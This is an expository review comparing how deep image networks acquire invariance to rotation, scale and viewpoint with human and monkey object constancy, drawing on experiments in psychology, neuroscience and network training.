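# Learned invariance to rotation, scale and viewpoint in deep networks, compared with human object constancy

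## What invariance and object constancy mean

Object constancy is the ability to recognise an object as the same one when rotation, distance or viewpoint changes its image. A chair forms very different images on the eye when seen from the doorway and from beside the window, yet people recognise it from both places. They can often do the same with an object they first saw a moment ago. *Visual perception of rotated chromatic and achromatic 3D stimuli in goldfish* (DeLong, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier experiments and reports some degree of object constancy in sheep, pigeons, goldfish and honeybees. Object constancy differs from size constancy, which concerns how big an object looks (a door seems to stay the same size as someone walks up to it), and from object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists.

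Deep networks, the computer programs that now do most automatic image recognition, recognize objects across changes in rotation, scale and viewpoint less consistently than people do. They consist of many layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that recent models that answer questions about images failed to cope with rotated versions of the same image, especially when the image was a symbolic sketch. Researchers disagree about how much of the human ability comes from learning and how much from the structure of the visual system. Networks can help them study this question because an experimenter can control everything a network has ever seen.

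### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, T for a transformation such as a quarter turn, and f for whatever a network or a brain computes from the image. Then f is invariant to T when

f(Tx) = f(x)

for every image x. Take a handwritten digit in dark pixels on a white ground, and let f count the dark pixels. Slide the digit three pixels to the right and the count stays the same.

Equivariance means that the result changes, but in a predictable way that mirrors the change in the input:

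f(Tx) = T′f(x).

In an example from *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026), f now returns the digit's centroid, the average position of its dark pixels. If the centroid was at column 10, row 12, the same slide moves it to column 13, row 12. Here T moves a whole picture, while T′ only adds three to a column number. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, point out that T and T′ need not be the same, and that invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

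Making every layer of a network invariant would be a mistake because, as Cohen and Welling argue, invariant features lose information about their spatial arrangement. If one detector registered only that an eye was present somewhere, and another only that a mouth was, later layers could not distinguish a face from a jumble of face parts. A sensible design therefore keeps the early and middle layers equivariant and becomes invariant near the output.

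Invariance alone is not enough for recognition, because a function that returns the number 7 for every picture is invariant to everything but can't tell one object from another. *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes the goal of object recognition as a "signature" that differs from object to object and varies by no more than a small amount ε when the object is transformed.

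That ε matters because real systems are invariant only to a degree. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, measure the degree by comparing two distances between a network's internal representations. The first, d, is the distance between the representations of an image and its transformed copy. The second, b, is the distance between the representations of two randomly chosen images, one of them transformed. Their score, (b − d)/b, is 1 when the transformation leaves the representation unchanged and 0 when it changes the representation as much as substituting a different image would.

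### Three transformations

In-plane rotation turns the picture of an object clockwise or counterclockwise, so no part of the object appears or disappears. Scaling enlarges or shrinks the picture, which approximates moving the object nearer or farther away. Each uses the same formula whether the picture shows a mug, a face or random noise. Rotation by an angle θ moves the point (u, v) to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ), and scaling by a factor s moves it to (su, sv). A program can therefore take one photograph and generate its entire orbit, which is the set of all images produced by applying every transformation of a given kind to one image. In practice, enlargement cannot restore detail the camera never recorded, and actually moving an object nearer changes the perspective a little as well as the size.

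Depth rotation turns the object itself, so that some surfaces come into view and others vanish. It is also called a change of viewpoint, and no such recipe exists for it. Put a mug at eye level with its handle to the right, and turn it a quarter so that the handle goes behind the body. The picture now shows a plain cylinder. A beaker of the same size and glaze, without a handle, would give exactly the same picture. Turn both by another quarter, and the mug shows a handle on the left while the beaker still shows none. One starting picture has two correct continuations, so no rule that works from the picture alone can produce both. (Strictly, T acts here on the object and not on the image, and invariance means that f gives the same result for two pictures of the same thing.)

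According to Leibo and colleagues, depth rotation depends on the object's three-dimensional structure, which a single image does not contain. Perfect invariance from one view is therefore impossible, but a system that knows how similar objects look when they turn can still achieve approximate invariance. For example, someone familiar with mugs may well suspect that a mug has a handle that is out of view. Unlike the other two transformations, then, a change of viewpoint requires knowledge about kinds of object.

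Human object constancy falls short of full invariance even in the easy cases. *Do the receptive fields in the primary visual cortex span a variability* cites the difficulty of reading upside-down text. People also tend to respond more slowly to objects rotated away from their usual upright orientation.

### How a classifier learns, and what augmentation adds

Training an image classifier starts with random weights and a large collection of pictures, each with a label such as "dog" or "bus". The network turns the pixels of a picture into one score per class. A formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the correct label. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times on further batches of pictures. Afterwards, the experimenter tests the network on pictures kept out of training.

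The label is the only guidance in this procedure, and it does not indicate whether two photographs show the same dog from two sides or two different dogs. If the network ends up treating turned and upright dogs alike, the cause is their shared label "dog", the network's structure, or some other regularity in the pictures.

Data augmentation exploits this by adding altered copies of training images, such as rotated or rescaled ones, under the same label. Bouchacourt and colleagues analyse the most common variety, the random resized crop, which cuts a box from anywhere in the picture, covering between 8 and 100 per cent of its area, and resizes the box to a standard size. This can enlarge an object to up to about 12.5 times its former area, and usually changes its position. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy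 on held-out pictures was 63.5 per cent without augmentation and about 70 per cent with random resized crops.

The effect also appears inside the network. *SEIS* (2026) compares two copies of ResNet-18, one trained with affine augmentation (shifts, rotations, scalings and skews) and one without. The deepest layer's invariance score was about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without. Equivariance in the deeper layers also rose, from about 0.45 to 0.62, so the augmented network did not become more invariant by discarding geometric information.

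Ordinary augmentation never includes depth rotation, for the reason the mug illustrates. Adding new viewpoints requires more photographs of the object or a three-dimensional model of it.

### Why convolution follows shifts but not turns or changes of size

For changes of position, many networks have structural help. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies each pixel under the grid by the weight lying over it and adds up the products. Princeton University's *Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of course notes, gives this 3 by 3 filter for vertical edges:

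```
1   0  -1
1   0  -1
1   0  -1
```

A person chose these nine numbers for this example, whereas training sets them in a working network. Suppose the left half of an image is bright (every pixel 1) and the right half is dark (every pixel 0). Over a uniform area, the filter's left and right columns cancel, and the output is 0. Where the left column lies on bright pixels and the right column on dark ones, the output is 3. If the edge shifts two pixels to the right, the 3s in the output do too, because the same nine weights apply everywhere. The filter is therefore equivariant to this shift, and T′ is the same two-pixel shift as T.

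Rotating the image a quarter turn puts the bright half above the dark half. Each row of pixels is now uniform from left to right and contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0 all along the edge. An equivariant filter would have given a row of 3s, which is the original response rotated with the image.

Cohen and Welling derive the general rule that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. A single filter's output therefore rotates with the image only if the filter looks the same after rotation. A network can get round this by learning rotated copies of its filters. A copy with rows of 1s, 0s and −1s would respond to the horizontal edge with a 3, and the outputs of a complete set of copies are together equivariant. But nothing in an ordinary convolutional network forces it to learn these copies.

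Changes in size cause a similar problem. If the image contains a bright vertical stripe one pixel wide on a dark background, the filter's output is −3, 0, 3 as it passes over the stripe. If the stripe is three pixels wide, the output is −3, −3, 0, 3, 3. Enlarging the first output three times would give three of each number, but the filter stays the same size when the stripe grows, so the outputs don't scale with it. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) describes convolution as in essence a brute-force search for a pattern across positions, and a standard network does not search across sizes in this way.

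Convolution provides only limited help even with changes in position. McGreivy and Hakim (2022) show in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* that it guarantees equivariance only for shifts by whole pixels, and this equivariance is not yet invariance. Many networks add pooling layers, which typically keep the largest value in each 2 by 2 block of outputs and discard its position within the block, but each such layer provides invariance only to very small shifts. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-18 was equivariant to translation but not invariant to it.

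### Trained and online invariance

Trained invariance is tolerance of a transformation for new examples of classes whose other members appeared transformed in training. For example, a network trained on thousands of photographs of dogs at every angle correctly labels a new, upside-down photograph of a dog. Online invariance is tolerance of a transformation for a new object after a view of only one or a few poses. A network would show it by seeing an unfamiliar brass tool once, in one pose, and then picking out the same tool, turned by 120 degrees, from a tray of similar ones. Biscione and Bowers (2021) draw this distinction in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* and observe that tests of convolutional networks usually measure trained invariance.

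Only the online kind resembles what people do. The dog classifier may have no general way of handling rotation. It could have learned separately what upside-down dogs and upside-down buses look like, which would give it nothing to apply to the brass tool. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, call this kind of invariance "example-based" and computationally trivial, since any system with enough memory and data can have it. Their human subjects did not need such examples. After seeing a Korean letter for a thirtieth of a second, people who knew no Korean could tell it from a similar letter, well above chance, when it reappeared at ten times or a tenth of the size.

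This does not show that the human ability is innate. The subjects had never seen the letters, but they had spent their lives watching other things change in apparent size. Han and colleagues say that what they call "intrinsic" invariance, the kind that extends to unfamiliar objects, may be hardwired or learned during development. Online invariance describes what a system can do with a new object, not how it acquired that ability, and much confusion in this area comes from conflating the two.

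### Where invariance can come from

A network's invariance can come from its architecture, its training objective or its training data. Properties that come from the architecture, such as convolution's equivariance to shifts, are built in, meaning that they are present before the network has seen any data. A contrastive training objective, for example, rewards the network for giving similar representations to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar representations to different pictures. This directly encourages tolerance of the alterations used in training, whereas class labels encourage it only indirectly. The training data contribute through the poses and sizes that the photographs happen to contain and through any augmentation.

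Experimenters can separate the effects of architecture, training and augmentation by varying one and holding the others fixed. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They tested trained and untrained copies, and training with and without augmentation. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts, and the transformer was slightly more invariant than the ResNet, although it lacks the ResNet's sliding filters. Standard augmentation added only a little. Training lowered invariance to in-plane rotation, however. Their explanation is that networks become tolerant of the ways in which photographs of one class actually differ, and lose tolerance of other changes. The result shows that more training does not always mean more invariance, though 2021 results from two networks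 may not hold for the much larger ones in use now.

Evolution is a further source of invariance in animals. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour and that animals are born with highly structured brain wiring, which lets them learn very quickly. But the genome cannot list every connection. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, treat it as a compressed description from which a far more complex circuit must grow. If a newborn animal recognises a rotated object before it has had any chance to learn, the ability is innate in that animal, though selection over many generations produced it.

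Comparing networks with animals is awkward because a network that starts from random weights has no evolutionary history. Its training may have to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and experience. If a network needs thousands of rotated images, that does not by itself show that an infant needs them.

The claim under test is that standard networks, meaning convolutional networks and vision transformers with no part designed for rotation or scaling, become invariant to a transformation only when trained on it. "Trained on it" could mean that the network must be trained on rotated views of the same object, of other objects in its class, or of any objects at all. The claim would hold in each case, but a network that tolerates rotated chairs after training on rotated buses has something close to the human ability, while one that needs training on rotated chairs is far from it. A standard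 network that trained only on upright objects and then matched new ones across rotations as well as people do would refute the claim.

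## How people recognise objects across rotation, size and viewpoint

Psychologists measure object constancy by counting mistakes and timing correct answers, and the two measures can give different results. Someone may recognise an upside-down kettle every time but take a tenth of a second longer than with an upright one, so accuracy alone would suggest perfect invariance. Object constancy also varies considerably between transformations and is strongest for changes of size.

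### Size and position

Han and colleagues tested how well people who knew no Korean could match Korean letters across changes in both size and position. They used 27 letters, each paired with another letter that served as the wrong answer. Subjects looked at a dot in the centre of the screen for a second, then saw the first letter for 33 milliseconds. After two more seconds of blank screen and dot, they saw a second letter for 33 milliseconds and judged whether the two were the same. The flashes were too short for an eye movement, so the experimenters knew where on the retina each letter fell.

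Ten subjects compared letters that spanned 0.5, 2 or 5 degrees of visual angle, the angle an object takes up at the eye. A thumb at arm's length spans about 2 degrees. Guessing would have given 50 per cent accuracy. Mean accuracy stayed above 85 per cent when one letter was four times the size of the other, and above 83 per cent when it was ten times the size. Neither figure differed significantly from accuracy with letters of equal size. Each subject completed only about nine trials per condition, so a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points could have gone undetected, but a large one could not. Three native Koreans, for whom the task was easy, scored above 92 per cent.

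Changes of position impaired recognition more than changes of size. The experimenters kept the size constant and showed the first letter at the centre of gaze and the second off to one side. Recognition of 2-degree letters held up out to 7 degrees, the farthest position tested, but recognition of half-degree letters fell significantly at 1 degree. Poor eyesight away from the centre of gaze explains part of this, but probably not all of it, since the Korean subjects scored above 85 per cent at the farthest positions where the newcomers were tested. That comparison is not perfect, because knowing a letter may also help a person read it when it is blurred. Subjects did even worse when they first saw a letter off to the side and then had to recognise it at the centre.

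Han and colleagues then gave the task to two small networks trained on handwritten digits. Augmentation varied the digits' size and position, so both networks had been trained to be invariant to size for digits. Neither saw a Korean letter in training. To get a same-or-different answer, the experimenters correlated a network's final features for the two letters and counted a correlation above a threshold as "same". They chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy in each condition, which favoured the networks. The ordinary convolutional network still did significantly worse than people when the size changed, though better than chance. It also did not reproduce the human loss of accuracy away from the centre.

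The other network did better on both counts. It takes ten crops of the image, all centred on the same point and each 1.5 times as wide as the last, and samples the wider crops more coarsely. It applies the same filters to every crop and keeps the strongest response across the crops. When a letter grows, it looks much the same in a wider crop as it did in a narrower one, so the final output hardly changes. The network samples only the central part of the image finely, which is why moving letters away from the centre impairs recognition most when they are small.

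The experimenters concluded from this that models of human vision should have scale invariance in their structure. The evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, that size tolerance learned on digits carried over poorly to letters in one small convolutional network. The network was trained only on ten digits, so it lacked the subjects' lifelong visual experience. The experiment doesn't show how a network with a richer training set would have performed.

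### Mental rotation and the cost of turning a picture

Rotation slows people down when they compare objects. The classic measurement is in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971), in which eight adults each judged whether the objects in 1,600 pairs of line drawings had the same shape. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two drawings showed the same object, rotated in the picture plane or in depth. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could align them and participants could not tell them apart by any single feature.

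In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, response time for matching pairs rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second at no rotation to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. This is a rate of roughly 60 degrees a second. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation in the plane. Subjects answered wrongly 3.2 per cent of the time, and all reported imagining one object turning until it lined up with the other, a process Shepard and Metzler called mental rotation.

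Their task differs from ordinary recognition, however, because both objects stayed in view and the subjects had to tell an object from its mirror image, which people rarely need to do when looking for something. In *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, Jolicoeur (1985) tested something closer to everyday life by having sixteen students name 36 watercolour drawings as fast as they could. Each drawing appeared once in each of six blocks of trials, at a different angle each time.

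In the first block the students took 129 milliseconds longer to name upside-down drawings than upright ones, and the delay grew steadily with the angle. Over the whole experiment, the error rate was no higher for upside-down drawings (4.7 per cent) than for upright ones (5.0 per cent). The delay was longer for black-and-white drawings than for coloured ones (280 milliseconds against 102 at 120 degrees). Colour may have helped because it stays the same when an object is rotated.

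The delay in naming rotated drawings shrank with practice. To find out what people had learned, Jolicoeur gave 36 more students five blocks with one set of drawings and then a sixth block with a new set. The delay returned in full, which showed that they had learned something about those particular drawings, not a general skill at recognising rotated drawings. Everyday familiarity with a kind of object did not reduce the delay. People named rarely encountered objects more slowly than common ones, but rotation delayed both by about the same amount.

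The delay in naming rotated pictures is well established, but it is less certain whether mental rotation causes it. Jolicoeur asked another group which way the drawn objects would face if they were upright, a question that seems to require mental rotation. Up to 120 degrees, the delay per degree matched the delay in naming, and he suggested that the same process might cause both. Rebecca Lawson and her co-authors later found evidence against this. They made objects appear to spin, either by actually turning them or by having people first stare at a rotating pattern, which creates an aftereffect of motion. The apparent motion sped up or slowed down decisions about left and right, depending on its direction, but had no effect on naming.

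### What practice with one orientation teaches

Practice might remove the delay in one of two ways. People could build a single description of the object that works at every angle, or they could memorise how it looks at each angle they have practised. Jolicoeur's results fit both explanations. Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, distinguished between them by training people at a few orientations and then testing them without warning at new ones.

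One study used seven invented letter-like characters, built from similar strokes in different arrangements so that no single stroke identified a character. Subjects learned names for three of them ("Kip", "Kef" and "Kor") while viewing them upright, and the other four served as distractors. In one version of the experiment, twelve people practised naming the characters upright and at clockwise turns of 105 and 210 degrees. At first, each degree of rotation added about 2.6 milliseconds to the response time. After twelve blocks of practice, each degree added only 0.5 milliseconds, and people were almost equally fast at all three orientations.

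Then the characters appeared at 21 new orientations as well. Over the first 96 trials, responses slowed by about 4 milliseconds for every degree between the new orientation and the nearest practised one, while the practised orientations stayed fast in the same block. If practice had produced a description that worked at any orientation, the new orientations should have been as easy as the old ones. People had evidently stored several views of each character and were aligning new views with them. The fit was not perfect, since people seemed to align characters near the 105-degree view with the upright view even though a practised view was closer.

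When people saw mirror images of the trained characters, they took the same time to name them at every angle. Tarr and Pinker explain this by pointing out that a single 180-degree flip in depth, about a suitably tilted axis, will align a reversed character with the original however far it has turned in the picture plane. They argue that naming time is constant because the flip is always the same size.

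The error rate is the most useful figure for comparing people with networks. In the block with the new orientations, people made mistakes on only about 1 to 3 per cent of trials, although they had never seen these characters at those angles, or outside the laboratory at all. Their accuracy therefore showed online invariance. They had made mistakes on about 5 to 15 per cent of trials in the first block, so practice had helped. It had also made them faster, but mainly around the angles they had practised.

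Stored views cannot fully explain how practice helps people recognise rotated objects, because Jolicoeur and Milliken found that practice also helped with objects people had seen only upright. In their study, people named a mixture of objects, half of them always upright and half at various angles. Afterwards, rotation slowed naming by the same small amount for both halves. Seeing upright objects among rotated ones had changed how people encoded the upright ones, which would not happen if memory held only one picture for each practised angle.

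According to Tarr, in *When does human object recognition use viewer centered reference frame*, people recognise a shape equally fast at all orientations when the order of its parts along a single dimension is enough to identify it. When they need to keep track of two dimensions at once, they mentally rotate the shape. An experimenter measuring rotation tolerance, in people or in networks, therefore has to make sure that the shapes can't be identified by a shortcut of this kind.

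### Turning the object itself

Shepard and Metzler's subjects handled depth rotation as easily as in-plane rotation, but they knew they were looking for turned objects and could take several seconds. People do much worse when nobody warns them. Rock, Di Vita and Barbeito (1981), in *The Effect on Form Perception of Change of Orientation*, showed 28 people seven unfamiliar bent-wire shapes for four seconds each and asked them to rate how attractive the shapes were. Then, with no mention of rotation, the subjects saw the seven old shapes and fourteen new ones for a second each and said whether they had seen each one before.

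Subjects recognised old shapes 82 per cent of the time when they appeared in their original pose. They also wrongly identified 22 per cent of new shapes as old, so a score near 22 per cent for turned shapes would mean that subjects did not recognise them.

| Axis of rotation | Recognised after 90° | Recognised after 180° |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis (seen from the side or from behind) | 43% | 86% |
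| Left-to-right axis (tipped away from the viewer) | 21% | 61% |
| Line of sight (in-plane rotation) | 46% | 57% |

Rotating a wire shape a quarter turn about the vertical axis roughly halved recognition, and tipping it a quarter turn eliminated recognition. Hidden parts, like the handle of the turned mug, cannot explain this, because every part of a wire shape stays visible. The shapes also hung half a metre away, close enough for the subjects to judge depth accurately with both eyes. The subjects therefore had the information they needed to work out the side view, but did not use it.

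The half turn about the vertical axis did not impair recognition, even though it moves every part of the shape farther in space than a quarter turn does. From behind, a wire shape looks roughly like the mirror image of its front view, and people tend to treat mirror images as the same. Recognition apparently depended more on the flat image on the retina than on the solid shape. Rock and DiVita's better-known 1987 study also used unfamiliar wire objects and also found that recognition depended on the view.

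These experiments measure what people recognise spontaneously, but people can recognise more with deliberate effort. In a companion experiment with flat wire figures, Rock and colleagues replaced three subjects who had caught on and were mentally rotating the figures. Those three answered slowly but recognised most of the figures. So people have a slow, effortful way to recognise unfamiliar shapes that they often miss at a glance.

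Rotation also impairs recognition of familiar objects, though less than for unfamiliar ones. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000), in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, confirmed that people find familiar objects harder to identify when depth rotation foreshortens them, as when a saucepan's handle points straight at the viewer. Rotating the picture in its plane made identification harder still, and the two effects did not interact.

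Laboratory tests may also underestimate how well people recognise objects across viewpoints, because outside the laboratory the viewpoint usually changes when the observer moves. Simons, Wang and Roddenberry found that people recognise objects better after moving to a new viewpoint themselves than after the object is turned by an equivalent amount. They traced the advantage to information from outside the eye, such as the body's own sense of movement, and ruled out the visible background as the cause. Subjects using a chin rest lack this information, as do networks that receive single photographs.

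### Structural descriptions or stored views

Results for wire shapes and kettles differ so much that two theories developed, each based on one kind of object. In 1987, Biederman proposed that the visual system describes an object as an arrangement of simple volumes, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, which he called geons. A mug is a cylinder with a curved tube on its side, while a bucket has the tube over the top. The textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Oxford University Press) describes this as storing objects in a "viewpoint-free" way.

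The volumes are easy to identify from most directions because some properties of their edges stay the same when the viewpoint changes. A straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, and a curved one nearly always looks curved, but apparent lengths and angles change with every turn. The theory therefore predicts that rotation in depth will impair recognition only slightly as long as the same parts stay visible, and more when parts disappear or new ones come into view.

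According to the rival theory, people store separate views of an object and recognise a new view by its similarity to them, or by transforming it to match. If so, performance should decline with distance from the nearest stored view, even when every part stays visible. In *Viewpoint-Specific Representations in Three-Dimensional Object Recognition*, Edelman and Bulthoff (2004) present a series of human experiments as evidence against the idea that people store objects as three-dimensional models independent of the observer.

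In a 1992 experiment, Bülthoff and Edelman taught people to recognise objects like bent paper clips from two views 75 degrees apart. When tested on new views, people made the fewest errors on those between the two learned views, more on those beyond them on the same axis, and the most on those rotated about a perpendicular axis. This pattern fits the idea that people blend stored views, which works best between those views. A complete three-dimensional model in memory would have worked equally well in all these directions.

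Biederman and Gerhardstein replied in 1993 that paper clips were unsuitable test objects. They set three conditions for immediate invariance to depth rotation: the object must break down into distinct parts, its arrangement of parts must differ from that of the other objects in the test, and the same arrangement must be visible before and after the rotation. Bent wires fail these conditions because each is a string of similar segments, distinguished only by lengths and angles. When objects met the conditions, they found that depth rotation impaired recognition little or not at all. This held, without practice, for briefly flashed pictures of familiar things and for unfamiliar objects made of distinctive volumes.

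Tarr and Bülthoff replied in 1995 that the three conditions leave out too much of human object recognition. People can tell apart two saloon cars or two faces, even though each pair has the same parts in the same arrangement. They argued that too many experiments had found an effect of viewpoint for it to be dismissed as an artefact of odd stimuli. They also doubted that part descriptions could sort objects into categories, as Biederman had designed them to do.

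The findings conflict less than the theories. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, reviewed evidence that changing the view impairs human recognition less, or not at all, when the objects are dissimilar, and noted that view-dependent and view-independent recognition may coexist. Structural descriptions suit objects with distinctive parts, such as a mug among lamps and chairs, while stored views suit objects that differ only in proportions, such as bent wires or individual faces. Telling a collie from other dogs requires finer distinctions than telling a dog from a chair, and depends more on the view.

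Neither theory explains much about where the ability comes from. A system could learn to extract parts or be born able to do so. Stored views require experience of the object, but the procedure that compares or blends them could also be learned or innate.

### Recordings from monkeys

Recordings from neurons provide more direct evidence on the same dispute. Most come from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that is critical for recognising objects. In 1995, Logothetis and Pauls reported that monkeys trained to recognise computer-drawn objects from a single view did worse as the objects turned away from that view. With three training views 120 degrees apart, the monkeys could often recognise every view in between for rotations about the same axis. Many neurons responded best to one view of a trained wire object, and less and less as it turned.

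This is what the stored-view theory predicts, but much of the evidence again came from wire objects. Ratan Murty and Arun showed monkeys pictures of 45 animals and everyday objects that the monkeys had not been trained on. Each appeared in two views, one in profile and one turned by about 45 degrees. Responses to the two views were significantly correlated in 84 of the 111 neurons they recorded, so a neuron that responded more strongly to certain objects in profile tended to respond more strongly to the same objects after the turn.

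The neurons' firing also changed within a fraction of a second, from depending heavily on the view to depending on which object was present. The shift was strongest for objects that resembled one another and foreshortened a lot, such as motorbikes. Pixel differences accounted for the early sensitivity to view. Part of the later invariance could come from stretching or shearing one view to fit the other, which needs no three-dimensional model. Invariance was present even when the monkeys saw only silhouettes, so an object's outline can be enough.

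In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* (2017), the same two researchers, Ratan Murty and Arun, then asked which invariances are harder. A fair comparison needs equal amounts of change, but there is no obvious way to equate a turn of 30 degrees with a reduction in size. They therefore turned ten objects in depth by 30 and 75 degrees, then shifted, shrank or rotated the original picture of each object until the total change in pixel brightness was the same. On average, the 75-degree turn matched a reduction to 71 per cent of the original size, a shift of 2.7 degrees of visual angle, or an in-plane rotation of about 40 degrees.

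For small changes, the 127 neurons kept their preferences about equally well across size, position, in-plane rotation and depth rotation. For large changes, 42 per cent of neurons stayed significantly consistent across size and position, but only 28 per cent across either kind of rotation. A simple classifier trained to identify the object from all the neurons together was most accurate about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared for changes of size, at about 120 milliseconds for position, and later still for the two kinds of rotation, which did not differ in timing. These comparisons matched the changes by how much they altered the image's pixels, and a different measure might narrow the gaps, but the order agrees with human behaviour, in which rotation slows recognition and a change of size has little effect.

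Ratan Murty and Arun also ran the pictures through VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network already trained on photographs. They found a similar ordering, with stronger invariance to size and position than to rotation or viewpoint. Convolution helps with position but gives no comparable help with size, so the architecture alone does not explain the ordering. The training images could explain it, because photographs show things at many sizes but mostly upright. Monkeys also see things this way, but the recordings came from adults with years of visual experience, so they do not show whether the monkeys' ordering is learned or inborn.

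People handle some changes in an object's appearance better than others, so a network that matches them need not handle every change equally well. It should recognise an unfamiliar character at ten times its original size with little loss of accuracy. It should also name a new shape correctly at any in-plane rotation, though it may use more computation to do so. When objects are rotated in depth, it should reliably recognise those with distinctive parts but can do much worse on bent wires, which people often fail to recognise from the side after a single look.

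## Training the same network with and without transformed objects

Experimenters control all of a network's visual experience, whereas adults and monkeys come to the laboratory having already seen many objects. They can train one copy of a network on objects in a single pose and another on the same objects rotated, resized or moved, then test both on new objects. The copies share a design and a training procedure, so any difference in their tolerance to these changes comes from the transformed images.

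### Changes of position

Early versions of this comparison concerned position. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) found that, in networks trained on handwritten digits, tolerance of shifts came more from augmentation than from architecture. This was an early sign that many researchers were wrong to expect training on shifted images to be unnecessary. Papers had long described convolutional networks as invariant to shifts by design, although convolution supplies only equivariance.

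Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested whether seven convolutional networks were invariant to translation by design. They shrank each training picture to 50 by 50 pixels and always put it at the same place on the left edge of a black canvas 224 pixels square. Once a network classified at least 95 per cent of the pictures correctly, they moved the same pictures around the canvas. Most networks trained from random weights failed after a short displacement, and AlexNet and the basic version of VGG16 fell to chance accuracy. Only DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, did well on most of the picture sets.

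Copies pretrained on ImageNet did better in every case. After learning handwritten letters at a single location, a pretrained copy of VGG16 identified 84 per cent of them across the canvas, compared with 5 per cent for a copy without pretraining and about 4 per cent for guessing. Biscione and Bowers suspected that the benefit came from random crops, which also shift the position of objects. They replaced ImageNet with small sets of simple pictures scattered over the canvas, and this was often enough. After training on scattered letters, VGG16 learned digits at one location and recognised 96.8 per cent of them across the canvas.

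To learn to recognise objects regardless of position, the network had to see the same letters in different places. In one experiment, each class of letter stayed within a single ninth of the canvas, with two classes in each ninth. The network saw letters all over the canvas, but when it then learned digits at one location, it could not recognise them elsewhere. Its earlier training had not rewarded it for treating a letter on the left like the same letter on the right.

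Further training could also destroy the invariance. Networks trained on images of three-dimensional objects scattered across a canvas reached at least 95 per cent accuracy. After more training on the same objects at one location, their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6 per cent. In this effect, known as catastrophic interference, new training overwrites the weights that supported an earlier ability. Teaching a network a new object in one pose and then testing it in others is therefore an unreliable test of online invariance, because the teaching may remove the tolerance being tested. For this reason, Biscione and Bowers also compared the networks' internal responses to shifted copies of unfamiliar pictures before any retraining. On a scale where 1 means identical responses, untrained networks nearly always scored below 0.2, and networks trained on scattered pictures averaged 0.83.

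### Six transformations, twenty classes

In their study of online invariance, Biscione and Bowers extended the method to in-plane rotation, scale, brightness, contrast and viewpoint as well as position. Their objects were three-dimensional computer models from the ShapeNet library, so the experimenters could show each one from any side. They drew each object without surface texture on a black background, from 90 camera positions, with ten directions around the object at each of nine heights.

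The training set contained 250 objects from each of ten classes: benches, bottles, buses, clocks, taps, jars, knives, laptops, rifles and tables. The test objects came from ten other classes: aeroplanes, bathtubs, cars, mobile phones, chairs, guitars, lamps, pots, sofas and ships. A harder test used ETH-80, a set of photographs of real objects such as cups, cows and pears, each taken from 41 viewpoints. The experimenters removed the backgrounds and colour from these photographs and left out the tomatoes because they looked like the apples in grey.

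Each copy of a network trained on only one transformation. The training images for the rotation copy, for example, showed objects turned by random angles of up to 180 degrees in either direction, but always from the same side. The images for a control copy showed every object in one standard pose.

Seven of the networks were standard convolutional designs published between 2012 and 2017 (AlexNet, VGG11, VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-201), and they learned to name the class of each object. An eighth network learned, without class names, to judge whether two pictures showed the same object. Its main part, adapted from VGG11, turned each picture into a list of 512 numbers. The absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists then went to a single output unit, which produced a dissimilarity score. Training pushed this score towards 0 for the same object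 and 1 for different objects. Half of the training pairs showed the same object under two random transformations.

Biscione and Bowers call this training self-supervised, but someone still has to know which pairs of images show the same object. They suggest that in life this information could come from continuity, since the image of a cup in the hand changes without a break.

### Judging whether two pictures show the same object

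The same/different network can judge unfamiliar objects without retraining. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage, averaged over three training runs. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Transformation | New classes, trained with it | New classes, trained without | Photographs, trained with it | Photographs, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 82.7 | 50.9 | 66.7 | 53.8 |
| In-plane rotation | 96.6 | 50.6 | 92.9 | 51.9 |
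| Scale | 95.1 | 50.7 | 92.9 | 53.3 |
| Position | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.3 | 51.4 |
| Brightness | 98.5 | 50.0 | 94.8 | 54.8 |
| Contrast | 97.9 | 52.2 | 93.3 | 54.3 |

After training on rotated benches and buses, the network could match rotated chairs and guitars almost perfectly, and it did nearly as well with photographs of cups and cows. This is online invariance, and it came from a standard convolutional network with no part designed to handle rotation.

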